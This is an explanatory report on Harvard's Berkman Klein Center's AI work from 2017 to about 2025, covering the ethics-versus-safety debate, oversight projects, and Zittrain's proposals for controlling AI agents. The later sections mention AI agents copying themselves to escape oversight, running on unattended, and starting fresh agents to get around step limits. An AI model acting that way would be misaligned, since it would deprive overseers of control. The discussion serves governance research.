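# Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and generative AI, 2023 to 2025

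## What the center was before ChatGPT

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society is a Harvard University research center whose members study how digital technology changes society and how law and policy should respond. Jonathan Zittrain and Charles Nesson founded it at Harvard Law School in 1996 as the Center on Law and Technology. The Berkman family gave it money the following year, and in 1998 it became the Berkman Center for Internet and Society. Harvard made it a university-wide center in May 2008, though it still sends its annual reports to the law school. It added "Klein" to its name in July 2016, when Michael R. Klein, a graduate of the law school, gave $15 million.

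For two decades the center mainly studied the internet, including copyright, censorship, privacy, broadband policy and children's safety online. Artificial intelligence became a large part of its work in 2017. Generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound from a prompt, became the main focus only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Much of the center's influence has come through projects that its members started and that later became independent. Lawrence Lessig, its first Berkman professor, co-founded Creative Commons in 2001 with help from fellows and students at the center. Creative Commons publishes free standard licenses that authors can use to let anyone copy or adapt their work without asking permission. Wendy Seltzer, a fellow, created Lumen, originally called Chilling Effects, an archive of letters demanding that material be removed from the internet. People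 who receive these takedown requests can submit them and read about their rights, and people who study online censorship can see who tried to remove what. Both projects reflect a preference for openness, which Zittrain and several fellows later brought to the dispute over open AI models.

### Who speaks for the center

A small staff runs the center day to day under an executive director. Urs Gasser, a Swiss legal scholar, held that post from 2009 to 2021. He made the key decisions with a board of directors, most of them Harvard law professors, according to the center's notice of his departure, *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic*. Zittrain was faculty director.

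A much larger community surrounds this core and changes every year. Fellows come for a year or more to work on their own projects, while faculty associates and affiliates usually have their main post elsewhere. They publish under their own names and do not speak for the center or for each other. In September 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* page, a running list of AI work, had 220 entries under "Our Work" and 648, about three quarters of the total, under "Community".

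Even "Our Work" is a loose category. It lists two open letters to the Massachusetts legislature, from 2017 and 2018, among the center's publications, but individual faculty, staff and researchers at Harvard and MIT signed them. The center does sometimes act as an institution. In August 2018 it joined the Partnership on AI, a forum that large technology companies set up to agree on good practice. In November 2022 the Cyberlaw Clinic, the center's teaching law practice, filed a comment on commercial surveillance with the Federal Trade Commission on behalf of the center and its projects. Most entries, though, are talks, papers or workshops, and inviting someone to speak is weak evidence that the center agrees with them.

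The written record is also incomplete. The center submits an annual report every August, but its reports page has nothing between the report for 2018–2019 and an update for 2024–2025. The five missing academic years include the one in which ChatGPT appeared. News items, event pages and announcements have to fill the gap. They show what the center did in public, but very little about what it spent or why it chose one project over another.

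### The 2017 AI initiative

In January 2017 the center and the MIT Media Lab, a technology and design laboratory, announced a joint program that became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. It both conducted research and gave money to others. The best single source on the initiative up to 2022 is an outside evaluation, *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022). Donors gave $26 million, according to the report: $10 million from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $10 million from the philanthropy Luminate, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation.

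The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative aimed for AI that "vindicates social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". The Berkman Klein Center said it took part because of a widening knowledge gap between a small group of AI experts and the many people living with their "black box" systems. On its website, the initiative listed the "near-term" areas it had chosen: AI in public administration and criminal justice, the quality of online information, and how people interact with autonomous machines such as self-driving cars.

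The initiative gave about $23.3 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. The center received $8.3 million and the Media Lab $6.2 million, together 62 percent of the total. Another $8.1 million went to organizations that the initiative's director, Tim Hwang, and the two host institutions found through their own networks. Etulain and colleagues describe the approach as a "Silicon Valley mindset", in which speed mattered more than formal procedure. Only $750,000, or about 3 percent, was awarded through an open call. Funds that give to people their managers already know tend to reproduce the managers' interests, and this one did. Nearly all its grants dealt with bias, surveillance, disinformation or accountability.

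The center's role was most concrete in criminal justice. Many American courts use risk assessment tools, software that estimates whether a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime, to help decide on bail and sentences. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in one of them. The open letters to the Massachusetts legislature urged it to weigh the costs and benefits more carefully before adopting such tools, and the center and the Media Lab, in reports to their funders, credited the letters with changes to the bill. In March 2018 Julia Dressel gave a talk at the center on her finding that COMPAS, a widely used tool, predicted new offenses no better than untrained people who answered an online survey. That December the center published a study of how states had bought and introduced the software, and it also built a public database of the tools in use.

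Zittrain himself went further in a 2018 paper with Chelsea Barabas, Joi Ito and other Media Lab researchers. They argued that the debate over whether courts' risk scores were accurate and fair had started from the wrong question. They thought courts should use data to learn what lowers a person's risk, and spend less effort predicting who will offend.

The output with the longest reach was probably *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which the center published in January 2020. Companies, governments and advocacy groups had been issuing statements of principle about AI at a great rate. Jessica Fjeld of the Cyberlaw Clinic, the lead author, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she felt she was "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day". She could see that the vocabulary recurred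 but not how alike the documents really were, so she and her co-authors laid 36 of them side by side and sorted their contents into eight themes:

- privacy
- accountability
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human control of technology
- professional responsibility
- the promotion of human values

The newer documents tended to cover all eight themes, and the paper took this as a sign that the discussion was converging. But agreeing on themes requires little, since a company can endorse fairness without changing a product. The definitions also matter for what came later. "Safety" meant that a system works as intended and resists attack. "Human control" meant mainly that a person can review an important automated decision. No theme was devoted to AI systems that their makers could no longer stop.

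The Berkman Klein Center also did teaching and advisory work. It brought attorneys general and their deputies from 36 states to its AGTech Forum for sessions on privacy and security. Its Assembly program teamed engineers and managers from technology companies with academics for a few months to build something. One team made the Data Nutrition Label, modeled on food labels, which describes a dataset's contents for developers before they train an AI system on it. With a New York cancer hospital, the team reviewed the major dermatology datasets and found that none of those it assessed was representative in skin color. Abroad, the center co-hosted a 2017 symposium on AI and inclusion with the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, with over 170 participants from more than 40 countries. An affiliate, Armando Guio Español, drafted Colombia's ethical framework for AI.

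The effects of this work are harder to judge. The evaluators counted more than 250 publications across the initiative. In a random sample of 45 academic pieces, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. About one grantee in four linked its work to a specific change in policy or industry practice, but that figure relies largely on grantees' own accounts. Of the 30 people Etulain and colleagues interviewed, 25 were grantees and three more came from the two host institutions. Only eight of 37 grantees answered the survey. The initiative had also never written down how its grants were supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct that theory afterwards and measure against it.

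The dates also undercut one of the claimed successes. The evaluation credits the initiative with foundational work on "information fiduciaries", the idea that internet companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Senator Brian Schatz drew on the idea for his Data Care Act, which he introduced in 2018 and again in 2021. But Zittrain and the Yale law professor Jack Balkin had set it out in *The Atlantic* in October 2016, before the initiative existed, though the initiative's money may have helped advance it later.

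Interviewees gave mixed assessments of community building, one of the main aims. Some were sure that a community for AI ethics and governance existed and that the center had helped build it. Others saw a healthy field in which computer scientists and social scientists were still largely separate. The center and the Media Lab did not sustain their collaboration, and nobody organized meetings across the funded projects.

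The center's own grants covered 2017 to 2019, and its visible AI work shrank once they ended. The "Our Work" section of its AI page has 48 dated entries for 2018, 16 for 2020 and three for 2022. The page lists only some of the center's work, and the pandemic and Gasser's departure must explain some of the fall. Still, the center was doing far less on AI in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, than in 2018. By then Assembly, its main AI program for practitioners, had become part of a new Institute for Rebooting Social Media.

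### Two communities, and the center's place between them

By late 2022, people who worried about AI fell roughly into two communities, with different reading lists, funders and conferences. One, the AI ethics community, consists of researchers and advocates who study bias, accountability, labor and concentrated power in AI as companies and governments use it now. When ChatGPT appeared, they could point to years of documented harm from face recognition that failed most often on darker-skinned women, risk scores in court, and hiring software that repeated old discrimination. In a well-known 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already warned that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, absorb the prejudices of the web text they learn from, use a great deal of energy, and produce fluent sentences without understanding them. Many in this community regarded talk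 of superhuman AI as a distraction that was convenient for the companies.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who worry about large-scale or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Many of its members expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work within decades. They held that nobody yet knew how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended, and that a race between companies would leave too little time to find out. To them, ChatGPT's fluency suggested that there was less time than most people thought.

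The division went well beyond Harvard. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, wrote in *Building the Field of Democratic AI* that even efforts toward democratic AI tend to focus on either the long-term future or immediate harms. The Berkman Klein Center later added a third group, the enthusiasts for fast progress, and called the three the AI Triad.

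Before ChatGPT, the center's AI work was almost entirely on the ethics side. Its speakers included Virginia Eubanks on automated systems that police the poor and Christo Wilson on gender bias in résumé search. None of the titles or summaries under "Our Work" from 2016 to November 2022 mentions extinction, superintelligence or an AI system escaping human control. Catastrophic risk was therefore not part of the public program, though people at the center may have thought about it privately. The initiative as a whole came a little closer to safety work, with a $250,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in the safety community. The grant was about 1 percent of the initiative's money and paid for surveys of what AI experts and the public thought about ethics and governance.

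The earlier event closest to this report's subject was a talk at the center on April 29, 2019, by Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, about competition between AI developers. People often say that competition will push AI companies to cut corners on safety, and the talk's announcement, *Having our cake and eating it too*, opens with the question of why this does not happen more often in other industries. Askell answered that companies ordinarily have reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators step in. If those incentives are too weak, for instance because buyers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one, competition can drive spending on safety below the level that would be best for society.

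A few months later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) concluded in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies face a collective action problem. Each might prefer that all of them be careful, but none wants to be careful alone, so they need ways to cooperate. This argument is standard in the safety community, but it applies to any harm that a developer can pass on to others, including harm from a biased hiring tool. Two of the incentives Askell discussed, liability and regulation, were subjects on which the center's many lawyers already had plenty to say.

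## 2023: oversight, law and a global conversation about generative AI

### Teaching after ChatGPT

The center's first meeting on ChatGPT was about schools. On December 8, 2022, eight days after the chatbot's release, researchers from the center met with staff from OpenAI and from Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, along with teachers, deans, lawyers and computer scientists. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The center published a write-up, *Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on the Future of Teaching*, on May 31, 2023.

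Participants discussed whether a chatbot could act as a "Socratic tutor" that leads a student to an answer through questions. One suggested that a written instruction to ask leading questions and hold back the answer might be enough. Anyone can write such an instruction, so teachers and curriculum designers might lose some of their say over what students learn. The group did not settle whether AI tutors would narrow the gap between rich and poor students, by giving everyone good teaching, or widen it, because some students would have better access.

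The participants were firmer on cheating. They agreed that developers should provide a quick and reliable way to identify machine-written text, but they expected detectors to be imprecise and advised schools to change their own policies rather than rely on the software. That advice was sensible, because OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 over its low accuracy. One participant proposed that regulation leave the content of a model's answers alone and require companies to have working systems for reports, complaints and monitoring. The write-up ends mostly with open questions about privacy, critical thinking and students' future jobs.

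Two of the organizations present had a stake in the answers. By its own timeline, Khan Academy first saw GPT-4 in September 2022 and began building prototypes with OpenAI that December. In March 2023 it released Khanmigo, a tutor much like those the participants had discussed. The write-up mentions the release but not the earlier work, which is relevant to its passages on the promise of AI tutors. In November 2023 Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called AI in education "an imperative" at a conference the center co-hosted, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Khan Academy CEO Says Using AI in Education is ‘An Imperative’* (2023).

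Two days after Khan spoke, metaLAB, the center's digital arts and humanities group, launched a more guarded effort, the AI Pedagogy Project. This free website is for college teachers in the humanities and other non-technical fields. Sarah Newman of metaLAB built it with a team made up mainly of students, after noticing early in 2023 that students were curious about AI tools while many of their teachers were worried and confused. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard's metaLAB Introduces AI Pedagogy Project* (2023), the site offers a guide to how AI works, an interactive tutorial on language models and a searchable collection of assignments that teachers wrote. Some assignments have students question a chatbot and critique its answer, and others need no AI.

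"We're not just celebrating this stuff," Newman said in Harvard Law School's *How artificial intelligence can help build real intelligence in the classroom*. She wanted any classroom use to address bias, the labor behind the models, environmental impact and media manipulation, which are common concerns in AI ethics. *Sarah Newman*, a profile on the American Association of Colleges and Universities website, reports that the project has reached over 200,000 people since its launch. If that figure counts page views, as web statistics often do, the number of people is smaller. Neither count would show how many teachers changed a course.

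### The oversight project

In spring 2023 the center began a project on the oversight of AI companies, called "Responsible Generative AI: Accountable Technical Oversight". Technical oversight here means people outside a company examining its models, through audits or access to its data. In *Responsible Generative AI*, the center gave three reasons for starting at once. First, generative AI could magnify old harms and create new ones. Second, the models were changing fast, and companies were blurring the line between research and product as they released them. Third, many of the rules lawmakers were considering relied on technical audits, but it was unclear what skills and tools auditors outside the industry would need.

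The center saw a tension between openness and security. Outsiders can study a model far more closely if they can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. But anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. The center described open-source models as "aspirational" and warned that they "may reduce abilities to curb malicious actors". This was a cautious position for the institution where Creative Commons took shape.

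Three online conversations followed in May. On May 8, Rumman Chowdhury, the center's Responsible AI Fellow and former head of a Twitter team that looked for harm from the platform's algorithms, spoke with Reva Schwartz, who led research on AI bias at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *How is Generative AI changing the landscape of AI harms?*, they discussed what, if anything, had changed about bias, false information and the automation of jobs. Later evidence suggests that much had changed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, an analysis of 499 publicly reported incidents, found a pattern of harm distinct from that of older AI. Most incidents arose from how people used a system, and the victims included people other than its users. The analysis could not cover harm that went unreported or had not yet happened.

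A week later Hendrickson, the center's executive director since Gasser's departure, interviewed the security technologist Bruce Schneier, an affiliate, for *Balancing Transparency and Security in Open Research on Generative AI*. They were to discuss how companies should weigh the public's need to understand these models against the risks of sharing training data or code. Security experts have argued about this tradeoff for decades, and they generally distrust "security by obscurity", the hope that hiding a system's design from attackers will keep it safe. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies that experience to AI and identifies ways AI differs from other security-critical systems. One obvious difference is that a software maker can usually patch a flaw once outsiders find it, while copies of a released model stay as they are.

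The last conversation, *Enabling Accountable Technical Oversight of Generative AI*, started from the complaint that people talked too much about passing laws and too little about what journalists and civil society could do. Chowdhury's guests were Julia Angwin, who had led ProPublica's investigation of risk scores used in court, and Brandon Silverman, co-founder of CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track which posts were spreading on Facebook. Their careers also show the limits of outside oversight. ProPublica could test the scores because a Florida county released them and public records showed who was arrested again. There is no comparable record of what chatbots tell people. CrowdTangle belonged to Facebook's parent company, Meta, which closed it in August 2024.

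Across the project, the risks the center named were propaganda, false but confident answers, bias, lost jobs, damage to public trust and democracy, and the treatment of the workers who make AI systems safe. It did not name extinction, loss of control over AI, or help with biological weapons. The phrase "malicious actors" could include people who want such weapons, but propaganda is the only malicious use the center described. The debate about extinction was too prominent in 2023 for anyone at the center to have missed it. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On May 30, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

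The omission matters more for the agenda than for the method. An outside tester with access to a model can look for racial bias or dangerous skills, so both communities had reason to want what the project sought. But the project produced little of it. Its page lists the three conversations, which total an hour and three quarters, and the write-up of the December meeting, but no report on audits or access to models.

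### A conference and its essays

From May 17 to 19, 2023, the center hosted a larger event, which it describes in *Co-Designing Generative Futures*. Its partners were BI Norwegian Business School, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, the Technical University of Munich and a worldwide network of internet research centers. Ninety-three people from six continents took part. The organizers wanted to learn how generative AI affects different populations, especially outside rich countries, and to keep working together afterwards.

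The invitation covered challenges "both short-term and long-term", but the seven essays the Berkman Klein Center lists focus on near-term subjects, such as children's media literacy, online harassment, friendship and the European Union's AI Act. Judging by their titles and summaries, none deals with catastrophic risk.

The earliest came out on the conference's opening day. Sylvan and Guio Español, in *Generative AI*, advised Latin American governments to avoid both bans and inaction. Elisabeth Sylvan was then the center's managing director, and Armando Guio Español was the affiliate behind Colombia's ethical framework. They made six proposals:

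- carry on with national AI strategies, with more public participation
- tell the public about the benefits as well as the risks
- set ethical guardrails and vet AI tools
- test rules in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies are temporarily exempt from some regulations, and draft a first AI law for the region
- teach AI skills, above all to women and children
- form a regional AI alliance

Sylvan and Guio Español had written that discussion of generative AI in Latin America was mostly negative. In July 2023, Maia Levy Daniel, a technology policy researcher at an Argentine university, disagreed with both their diagnosis and their remedy in *AI Regulation in Latin America Requires a Thoughtful Process* (Levy Daniel, 2023). Levy Daniel pointed to judges in Colombia, Bolivia, Mexico and Peru who had used ChatGPT in rulings and seemed keen to publicize it, and to a Costa Rican AI bill that legislators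 had ChatGPT write.

Her objection to a shared approach is stronger. Governments copy bad laws from each other as easily as good ones, and she cited authoritarian countries that had adopted problematic parts of Germany's law on online content. A duty to "vet" AI tools could likewise be used for censorship where courts are weak. Sylvan and Guio Español did ask for laws grounded in human rights, but they did not explain how governments would be held to that standard. Levy Daniel did not oppose cooperation itself. By February 2025, more countries in the region were drafting or passing AI bills, and she had published *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, in which she still insisted that each country's rules fit its own context.

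Petra Molnar, a faculty associate who studies border surveillance, wrote about migrants. Governments often try new technology on them, and they have little power to refuse it. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Building Knowledge about Generative AI with Mobile Populations* (2023), she argued that real participation "requires ceding space, meaningfully redistributing resources", and helping affected communities tell their own stories. By that standard, a three-day international conference at Harvard is a modest start.

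### Artificial intelligence and the law

In July 2023 Harvard Law School and the Berkman Klein Center announced the Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and the Law, based at the center. Its directors were two law professors, Oren Bar-Gill, who studies contracts and consumer markets, and Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama. Twelve colleagues, including Zittrain and Lessig, formed an advisory board. The agenda covered consumer and investor protection, false advertising, privacy, misinformation and discrimination, as well as the use of AI in legal practice and in courts. The initiative opened with short talks on October 17.

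In their own research, the directors study algorithms that set a different price for each customer. Bar-Gill explained to Harvard Magazine how these algorithms can help or harm buyers. They estimate the most that a person will pay, which depends on her income, how much she wants the product, and her mistakes about it. Pricing by income or interest can be good for buyers, because people who could not or would not pay the standard price may get a lower one. Pricing by mistakes can harm them. Suppose a gym membership is worth $300 a year to a woman who would pay $500 because she overestimates how often she will go. A seller who detects this can charge her $499, leaving her $199 worse off than if she had never joined. A customer who correctly values the membership at $500 may pay the same price but loses nothing.

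The cases are hard to tell apart because a seller's software may detect only that someone will pay $499, not why. Bar-Gill and Sunstein suggested forbidding algorithms to price by a customer's lack of sophistication. Where nobody can inspect the algorithm, regulators could check whether less sophisticated customers pay more. This second test is practical but imperfect, because if those customers also tend to be poorer, a discount for low income could hide a surcharge for lack of sophistication.

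Bar-Gill and Sunstein expanded a 2023 paper with the computer scientist Inbal Talgam-Cohen into a book, *Algorithmic Harm* (2025). The book argues that algorithms help well-informed buyers but can seriously hurt those who lack information or misjudge their own future. In *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) discussed the drawbacks of banning personalized prices and how feasible their remedies are. Bar-Gill had by then left Harvard for New York University (Harvard Law School, *Faculty Books in Brief*, 2025).

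This is careful work on a real problem, and it could have been written before ChatGPT, since pricing algorithms are much older. The initiative's announced agenda did not include catastrophic risk, although liability law bears on it directly. Askell had named lawsuits as one reason companies make safe products. Harvard Law School's *Student Orgs & Journals* page lists a February 2026 student event on the subject, a talk by the law professor Gabriel Weil on using tort law to make AI companies bear the cost of the catastrophic risks they create.

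### A new director and an argument about "doomers"

In June 2023 Hendrickson stepped down as executive director to become the center's first Global Technology Governance Fellow, and the board made Sylvan interim director while it searched for a successor. According to the center's *Berkman Klein’s Sue Hendrickson Becomes First Global Technology Governance Fellow*, Hendrickson planned to continue the work on technical oversight with Chowdhury, and to join Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, in studying online extremism and harms from language models. Sylvan wanted the center to support research that "both commends and critiques" the pace of technology. That autumn the center launched its Applied Social Media Lab.

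On June 14, Hendrickson and Chowdhury published an opinion piece, *Artificial intelligence doesn't have to be inhumane*, in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. They replied to "doomers" who warn of extinction that "life isn't a movie." Their worst case was a world that pursues efficiency at the expense of people. They described software that fires workers by automated email, and content moderators who earn less than $2 an hour and are traumatized by what they see. They also objected to "moral outsourcing," arguing that anyone who asks whether AI will destroy or save us forgets that people decide to build it. They proposed an independent global body that would work with governments, companies and researchers, and whose mission would be human flourishing.

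Hendrickson signed as executive director, so this is the closest the center's leadership came to a statement on catastrophic risk in 2023. It was still a personal statement, which *The Hill* printed as the contributors' own view and the center filed under "Community".

The piece gives no reason to think the doomers are wrong. The remark about movies is a joke, and most of the AI safety community would accept the point about moral outsourcing, since its complaint is that companies choose to build systems they may be unable to control. The two sides were also closer on remedies than the tone suggests. About three weeks earlier, OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. They wanted it to inspect the most capable systems, whereas Hendrickson and Chowdhury did not specify any powers for the body they proposed. Without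 a right to inspect anything, it would have trouble even finding the harms they cared about.

### Three factions, or two

In September 2023 Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist and fellow affiliate of the center, published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay about the dispute over AI. They called the AI safety community "doomsayers" and the AI ethics community "reformers", and they counted Chowdhury among the reformers. They described a third group, the "warriors", as people who talk about national security and competition with China, some from conviction and some for money. Schneier and Sanders largely sided with the reformers. They wanted stronger limits on corporate power, mandatory transparency during AI development, and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones.

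They argued that many of the doomsayers keep building AI, which shows that a pause is unrealistic. They also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects any existential danger to come slowly enough for people to change course, and warned that longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, could lead a dogmatic believer to sacrifice people alive today. They did not reject the extreme scenarios outright but feared that talking about them would draw attention away from present harms.

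Safety researchers have answers to each of these. People who fear a technology may still build it because they expect rivals to. Askell and her co-authors described this collective action problem, which is a reason for common rules. Slow-moving danger is manageable only if somebody is measuring it and companies are willing to stop. The worry doesn't depend on longtermism, because a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are already alive. The fear of distraction was reasonable in 2023, but later evidence points the other way, at least for public opinion. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. These results don't show how legislators divide their limited time.

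The essay is weakest on motives. Schneier and Sanders supported some of their claims about what rich safety advocates believe only with "reportedly" or "widely believed". Hinton, whom they placed among the doomsayers, had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers, which someone who craves power would be unlikely to do. A warning can also be both self-serving and true, as Schneier's later writing shows. In a 2026 post on Schneier on Security, he suspected Anthropic of hinting at the hacking skills of its Mythos model to raise the company's value. But he also called the truth "scary", because AI systems from several developers, including open-source systems, had become very good at finding security flaws.

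OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. In the British magazine Prospect around the turn of 2024, Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar and faculty associate, interpreted the episode as a clash between doomers, who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and accelerationists, who think that delay leads to deaths. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, so the episode is weak evidence of a clash of ideas. Zuckerman's more interesting claim is that the two camps are related. He used the acronym TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a family of movements running from transhumanism to longtermism, and observed that both camps claim to act for countless future people.

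He recommended humility about the distant future because people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience, as the record of foreign aid suggests. He would rather look at the lasting effects of systems already in use. For example, one large collection of training text, drawn from 15 million websites, leaned heavily toward American and British sources, and models trained on it may pass on that slant for a long time.

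Humility is a good response to detailed plans for the next million years, but a weaker one to forecasts about machines that companies intend to build within a decade. Being unsure whether a bridge will hold is a reason to test it before people cross. The intellectual history of these fears doesn't settle much either. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears through decades of work on neural networks, and their arguments would need an answer even if no transhumanist agreed with them.

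## 2024: AI agents, open models and the first series with safety students

### Zittrain on AI agents

While others at the center argued about doomers, Zittrain wrote about AI agents, systems that take a goal from a person and act toward it with little supervision. Companies were just starting to sell them when he published *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, in his own name, in *The Atlantic* in July 2024. That October he went through the essay's argument on the Lawfare podcast, in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

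Zittrain describes an AI agent by how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, how much it can do outside the chat window (such as ordering a pizza or trading shares), and how long it keeps running after the person who started it has stopped paying attention.

Zittrain's examples of what can go wrong mostly predate ChatGPT. Two sellers on Amazon once listed the same used book. One apparently used a rule that set its price 1 percent below the other's, while the other set its price about 30 percent above the first's. Each rule made sense as long as nobody else was using one. Together they raised the price by almost 29 percent a round, enough to take a $20 book past $1 million in 43 rounds, and the real listings did reach the millions. He sees a similar pattern in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, though he grants that the investigations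 were inconclusive about its cause.

Agents could also do deliberate harm for a long time. Someone with a grudge might put $500 into an agent that follows a person around the internet and harasses her under hundreds of names, then forget about it while the agent carried on. Zittrain compared abandoned agents to space junk, which nobody takes responsibility for and which makes more junk when it collides. He worried that people could lose control of even an AI that isn't very clever if it was left running and connected with nobody in charge.

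He proposed three remedies. The first comes from the law of agency, under which someone who acts for a client must put the client's interests first. A financial adviser who recommends a bad investment for the commission breaks this duty, and the maker of a free shopping agent may face the same temptation, because it has to earn money somehow. Zittrain would extend to agents the duty of loyalty that he and Jack Balkin had proposed for internet companies. In a 2025 conversation with the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), he asked what agents owe to their users and to society at large. A duty to society is needed too, because loyalty protects only the user, and a perfectly loyal agent would serve the man with the grudge.

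The second remedy copies a rule for internet traffic. Each packet of data carries a "time to live", a limit on how many times routers can pass it on. When the count runs out, a router discards the packet, so a lost packet cannot circle forever. An agent would stop after a set number of steps until a person revived it, and a label showing a limit of a million steps would warn others to be careful. The analogy is weak in one respect, because packets have to pass through routers that enforce the limit and agents have no such checkpoint. An agent could also start a second agent with a fresh count.

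The third is a kind of license plate for agents. The data an agent sends would carry a label showing that it came from an agent and providing a way to reach the person behind it. The public would see the label but not the person's name, as with license plates on cars. Companies that labeled their agents would get a cap on their liability. Unlabeled agents would draw suspicion, for example from a pizza shop that received an order for a thousand pizzas from one.

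Zittrain drew here on other people's work, including *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, which points out that regulators can't hold malicious users to account without some way to identify them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan also co-wrote, adds that training an agent to behave well does not assure the people it deals with that a human will answer for it. A later workshop at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, listed by the Berkman Klein Center, discussed license plates for agents and how anonymous they should be. The newsletter AI Frontiers describes a design from a workshop in which an outside registry ties each agent to a legally responsible person and issues it a pseudonymous identifier.

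License plates work on roads partly because police can stop a car without one. Online, shops and banks would have to do the enforcing, and they would have to be willing to turn customers away. The liability cap is also a real concession, because the victims of a large accident would bear any losses above it. A cap benefits the company only if courts would otherwise hold it liable. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report Zittrain recommends from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, predicts disputes over how existing law applies to agents.

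### Laboratory tests and open models

Zittrain spoke more broadly in an interview in *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, the Berkman Klein Center's 2024–2025 update magazine. The interviewer asked about the promises sixteen AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to define how much risk they would tolerate from frontier models, the most capable of their time. Zittrain found it reasonable to test in a laboratory whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, and perhaps whether it will copy itself and escape human oversight. But he thought much more could go wrong "between the lab and the street".

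The booksellers are an example, because testing either pricing rule alone would have revealed no problem. He proposed a modest remedy, that companies keep an inventory of what they deploy, which regulation could "lightly require". An inventory would help investigators after an accident, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, as the laboratory tests are meant to do.

Zittrain was warmer about "if-then" rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model gaining a dangerous skill. Lucas Schmuck, a student researcher, was studying them for the center. Zittrain thought they might pass more easily because nobody has to obey them yet, and he noted that many laws already apply only to companies above a certain size. The drawback is the work of writing rules that may never take effect. He did not discuss who would check whether the condition had been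 met, and a company that tests its own models has a reason not to find a skill that would trigger a rule.

Zittrain had long favored openness over control on the internet, but he was less sure about open-source models, saying the picture "could be murkier with AI". Advanced AI would add to the power of governments or a few companies if only they had it, but making it available to everyone could lead to serious harm, whether deliberate or accidental. Since open models already existed and were not going away, he wanted the center to spend the next year working out how to combine "democratization and safety". He also suggested subsidizing computing power for students and tinkerers.

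In an *Atlantic* article that the magazine reprinted, Zittrain wrote that having many models makes people less likely to treat any one of them as an oracle, although it also makes a bad answer harder to correct everywhere. ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to produce his name, because OpenAI had added a crude filter after a check on what the model said about him. He argued that companies should disclose such interventions. If two or three models end up answering everyone's questions, the public needs a say in how their makers shape the answers, and an independent record of those choices.

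### The dispute over compute

Compute regulation means controlling AI by tracking or limiting the chips and data centers used to train it. Zittrain named Lawrence Lessig and Yonadav Shavit, a former Harvard graduate student, as two people close to the center who favored it. He found Lessig's support striking because Lessig was known for warning that governments could use technology to overpower their citizens. Zittrain did not give Lessig's reasons, but in August 2024 Lessig had signed a letter with Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supporting SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing. The governor vetoed the bill the next month.

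Shavit's case starts from the collective action problem that Askell and her co-authors had described. Even companies that want to be careful, wrote Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, may have no way to check whether their rivals are being careful too. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) His model was nuclear arms control, in which inspectors verify that countries use their uranium for power and not bombs. The system would work in three stages:

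1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software saves a copy of the model weights the chip is holding and records a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only those weights could produce.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the company must produce the matching transcript. They rerun parts of the training on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, so that the company's secrets stay private.
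3. Governments register each specialized chip from the factory onward, so that nobody can train on a hidden stockpile. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough.

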